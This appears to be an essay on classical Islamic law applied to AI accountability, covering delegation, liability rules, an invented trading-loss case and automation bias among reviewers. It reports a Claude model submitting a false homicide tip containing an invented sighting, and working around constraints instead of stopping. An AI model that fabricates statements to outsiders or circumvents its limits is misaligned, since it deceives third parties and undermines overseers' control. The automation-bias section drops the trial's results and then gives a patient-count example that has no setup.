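Officials need stricter rules because they have power over people who did not choose them. Al-Mawardi distinguished ministers of delegation from ministers of execution. A minister of delegation runs affairs by his own judgement, so he needs nearly all of the ruler's qualifications, including the ability to reason independently about the law. A minister of execution carries out what the ruler has decided. He must be honest and intelligent, but al-Mawardi did not require him to be a legal scholar or even a Muslim.

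Suppose a ministry stops welfare payments to families whose income exceeds a legal limit. A program that compares each income with the limit only carries out a decision people have made. If the ministry instead trains a program to predict which families no longer need help, the program weighs the evidence in a way no official has chosen, and al-Mawardi would not have given that discretion to anyone unqualified to use it. This is a better reason for officials to decide such cases themselves than a general appeal to trust.

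The line between judging and executing is hard to draw in practice. A program with 500 fixed rules may leave no official able to explain why a family lost its money. But officials could study and debate a simple scoring formula until they could fairly call it their own decision. A jurist would have to ask whether the officials understand the standard the program applies and have knowingly adopted it.

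Al-Mawardi thought that rulers had to appoint deputies, since nobody can manage a whole community alone, and he noted that Moses asked God to make his brother Aaron his minister. But the ruler had to review what his minister did, confirm what was right and correct what was wrong. He also listed personal oversight among the ruler's duties, and warned rulers against relying on delegation to make time for pleasure or even worship, because a trustworthy man may turn traitor. He cited Qur'an 38:26, where God makes David a khalifa and tells him to judge, and reasoned that God had not been satisfied with delegation alone.

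Here a classical jurist links the word khalifa with a duty to supervise in person. A minister could fulfil this duty by examining a sample of automated decisions each week and correcting the errors, but not by signing a contract with a software company and never looking at the results.

### Who pays when software causes harm

Daman, or liability for a loss, is easier to assign than guilt before God because it does not require sin. Someone can also sin without being liable. In an example from Zulkepli and colleagues, a bank that uses a customer's personal data without permission has sinned even if the customer loses nothing, but it owes compensation only if the misuse harms the customer.

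Jurists distinguish two ways of causing a loss:

- A *direct causer* (*mubashir*) must pay for the harm his action does, even if the action was lawful. A man who trips and falls on a neighbour's vase has to replace it.
- An *indirect causer* (*mutasabbib*) must pay only if his action was impermissible and its connection with the harm is firmly established. Someone who digs a hole in a public road pays for the traveller who falls in, but someone who digs on his own land does not.

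When one person causes harm directly and another indirectly, the direct causer is normally the one who pays. For example, if someone pushes a traveller into a hole that another person dug, the person who pushed is liable, not the digger.

AbuTaleb and colleagues argue that AI can be neither kind of causer, because both categories apply only to a mukallaf. That reason is open to doubt, since a child is not a mukallaf either, yet jurists still require compensation for what a child breaks. AI's lack of ahliyyah, or legal capacity, is a better reason. An infant can own property, so a custodian can pay for the damage out of the infant's money, but software owns nothing. This could change if a state made AI a legal person with its own assets, a possibility that the Fiqh Academy wants scholars to study.

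Once the software is ruled out, the person using it could still be either a direct or an indirect causer, and which one he is decides who bears the loss when nobody has been careless. For example, a well-designed, well-maintained self-driving van might scrape a parked car. If the van is only an instrument, its operator directly caused the damage and must pay. If he only set events in motion, he is not liable because he did nothing impermissible, so the car's owner bears the cost. AbuTaleb and colleagues call AI a tool, which suggests that the operator should pay, but they also tie liability to negligence and foreseeable harm, which suggests that he should not.

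Olalekan (2018), in *Autonomous Vehicles and Tortious Liability*, looks for an answer in the rules on animals, which also move by themselves. In one hadith, Muhammad exempts injuries caused by animals from legal claims, and Hanafi jurists inferred that the owner of an animal that breaks loose owes nothing. Another hadith makes a person liable if an animal they left in a public road or market tramples somebody. Most jurists reconciled the two by asking whether the owner had been negligent.

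A person accompanying an animal is liable for damage it causes, whether he owns it, hired it, borrowed it or took it unlawfully. The Hanafis held the person leading an animal liable for damage by its front feet, and the person driving it from behind liable for damage by its back feet.

These rules attach liability to control more than to ownership. They do not fit a sleeping passenger in a driverless taxi very well, because the passenger controls only the destination. The company that can stop the taxi remotely is more like an animal's rider. Olalekan is unclear about empty cars, citing the rule that exempts the owner of an unaccompanied animal but concluding that the owner of an unaccompanied car is liable.

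Manufacturers also have a duty to test for foreseeable risks. To encourage innovation, Olalekan would let lawmakers shield manufacturers who take due care from some lawsuits. A *takaful* fund, a form of mutual insurance, could then compensate victims, such as an injured cyclist, without anyone having to establish who decided that the car should turn.

AbuTaleb and colleagues reject comparisons of AI with a trained dog or a young child, arguing that people can constrain AI by design, using guardrails, certainty thresholds, extra checks or human approval. Zulkepli and colleagues reject the comparison with a child because a child grows into full legal responsibility and software does not. But people can also put a dog on a lead, and most jurists made the owner liable for negligence, so the animal rules already cover much of what AbuTaleb and colleagues want. They also list human approval as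 one safeguard among several, so by their own account a company can take responsibility for its software in other ways, such as fixing a car's crash rule in advance.

### A trade that loses $12,000

Some trading programs sell a client's shares without instructions when they predict that the market will fall. Zulkepli and colleagues worry that these programs may go beyond what the client authorized. They conclude that people or legal entities, such as banks, remain liable, but they do not say how to divide a loss. An invented case shows how the classical rules might divide one.

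A client gives an Islamic bank $100,000 to invest as her agent. The contract allows the bank's software to sell up to $20,000 of shares a day without asking her. One afternoon prices fall by 20%, and the software sells shares that were worth $60,000 that morning for $48,000. Prices recover the next day, so she is $12,000 worse off than if the software had done nothing.

Investigators find that the developer released an update without testing it, and that the update removed the daily limit. They also find that an alarm alerted the bank's staff after the program had sold $50,000 of shares. The staff ignored it while the program sold another $10,000.

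| Shares sold, at the morning price | Loss | What went wrong | Who finally bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first $20,000 | $4,000 | Nothing, since the contract allowed these sales | The client |
| The next $30,000 | $6,000 | The untested update removed the limit | The developer |
| The last $10,000 | $2,000 | The bank's staff ignored the alarm | The bank |

The client bears $4,000 of the loss because an agent, like the keeper of a deposit, is not liable for ordinary losses. The bank owes her the other $8,000 because it exceeded her instructions. It can then claim $6,000 from the developer, so she does not have to pursue a company she has no contract with.

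Different facts would change how the loss is divided. If no reasonable test would have revealed the fault, the developer could argue that it was only an indirect causer and had done nothing impermissible, and the bank would probably have to absorb the $6,000. If the client had asked the bank to remove the daily limit, all the sales would have been within her instructions and she would bear the full $12,000. A court might also hold the bank partly responsible for installing an update it had not tested itself.

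The client's claim does not depend on whether an employee approved each sale. If a trader had misread the limit and sold the same shares by hand, the bank would still owe her $8,000.

Real losses can be much larger. Zulkepli and colleagues cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost heavily in 2012 when a software error triggered unintended trades. They also cite the property company Zillow, which lost more than $500 million after its pricing program led it to overpay for houses in 2021.

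### A police tip that nobody ordered

According to AbuTaleb and colleagues, Islamic law always traces accountability back to human choices. Tracing it is fairly easy in the invented trade, because people gave the program its task and were supposed to limit it. It is harder when an AI system does something nobody asked for.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which the company's Claude models acted on real websites in ways the company had not intended. In one category, Claude submitted sensitive forms when it should not have. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) details one case. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was visiting randomly selected web pages, inventing example tasks for each page and carrying them out. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it submitted a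 form saying that it might have information about a case. The police found out in October, when Anthropic told them. The site had recorded the tip as spam, and it never reached an investigator.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes more of the company's account. Anthropic had forbidden Claude to open or sign into accounts, buy anything, give out personal details or send anything destructive, but it had not ruled out submitting forms. Claude wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene, but the site contained no description of the killer.

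People at Anthropic did make choices that led to the tip. They let a model act on live websites without anyone approving what it sent, and their list of prohibitions had a gap. They could have foreseen that random pages would include forms with serious consequences. Anthropic's response also supports AbuTaleb and colleagues' point that design can constrain AI. The company turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked, a restriction it could have imposed earlier.

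Those choices may amount to carelessness, but nobody at Anthropic told the lie. A person who invents a sighting for the police has sinned by lying. No employee appears to have known about the tip when Claude sent it or to have intended to deceive anyone, and on the jurists' view of taklif, Claude cannot sin. The police therefore received a false statement, but nobody is guilty of lying. Daman adds little, because the tip caused no loss that a court could measure. If detectives had spent a week following it up, Anthropic could have paid for their time, but the payment would not have made anyone guilty of the lie.

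AbuTaleb and colleagues hold people responsible because people can constrain AI. This reasoning is less convincing when a constraint exists but the model gets around it. According to Fortune, Anthropic said that in most of the behaviour it reported, Claude worked around an obstacle instead of stopping.

A rule that Olalekan reports about dangerous animals fits these cases better. In the Hanafi and Maliki schools, an owner is liable if a neighbour has warned him about the animal and he lets it loose anyway. Anthropic has now published such a warning, so a developer who later gives a similar model the same freedom will find it hard to claim surprise.

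An employee who had to approve every form would probably have stopped this one. The case is a good argument for requiring human approval before an AI system contacts outsiders, at least in tests, where a delay does little harm. It does not show that an employee should also have approved each page Claude read.

### Whether reviewers notice mistakes

Approval protects people only if the person giving it notices errors. AbuTaleb and colleagues warn of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, and report research in which fluent AI text made users reluctant to check it.

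Qazi and colleagues tested this on doctors in Pakistan in a randomized trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025). They gave 44 doctors six written cases each, along with diagnostic advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The doctors could use the advice or ignore it, and all had taken training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. For 22 of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the six cases.

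The doctor can also overrule correct readings. If she catches six mistakes but changes ten correct readings, 34 patients get a wrong result, four more than if nobody had checked.

More accurate software would help patients, but a reviewer who rarely sees an error may become less alert to the next one.

Automation bias weakens the argument that a human should decide because AI makes mistakes, since the human may repeat those mistakes. It also matters for the kind of supervision al-Mawardi required. A keeper who leaves jewellery with a guard who is always asleep has neglected it, and a hospital that relies on a doctor who approves almost everything the AI suggests has arguably neglected its patients. Her signature gives the patients someone to blame but doesn't make them safer. Blaming her is also unfair if the hospital allows her only a few seconds for each scan.

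The hospital could test its reviewers by occasionally giving them practice scans with known errors in the software's reading. If they caught only two errors in ten, it could give them more time or have them record their own opinion before seeing the software's. If neither change helped, improving the software or getting a second reading from a different system would help patients more than continuing to have reviewers sign off.
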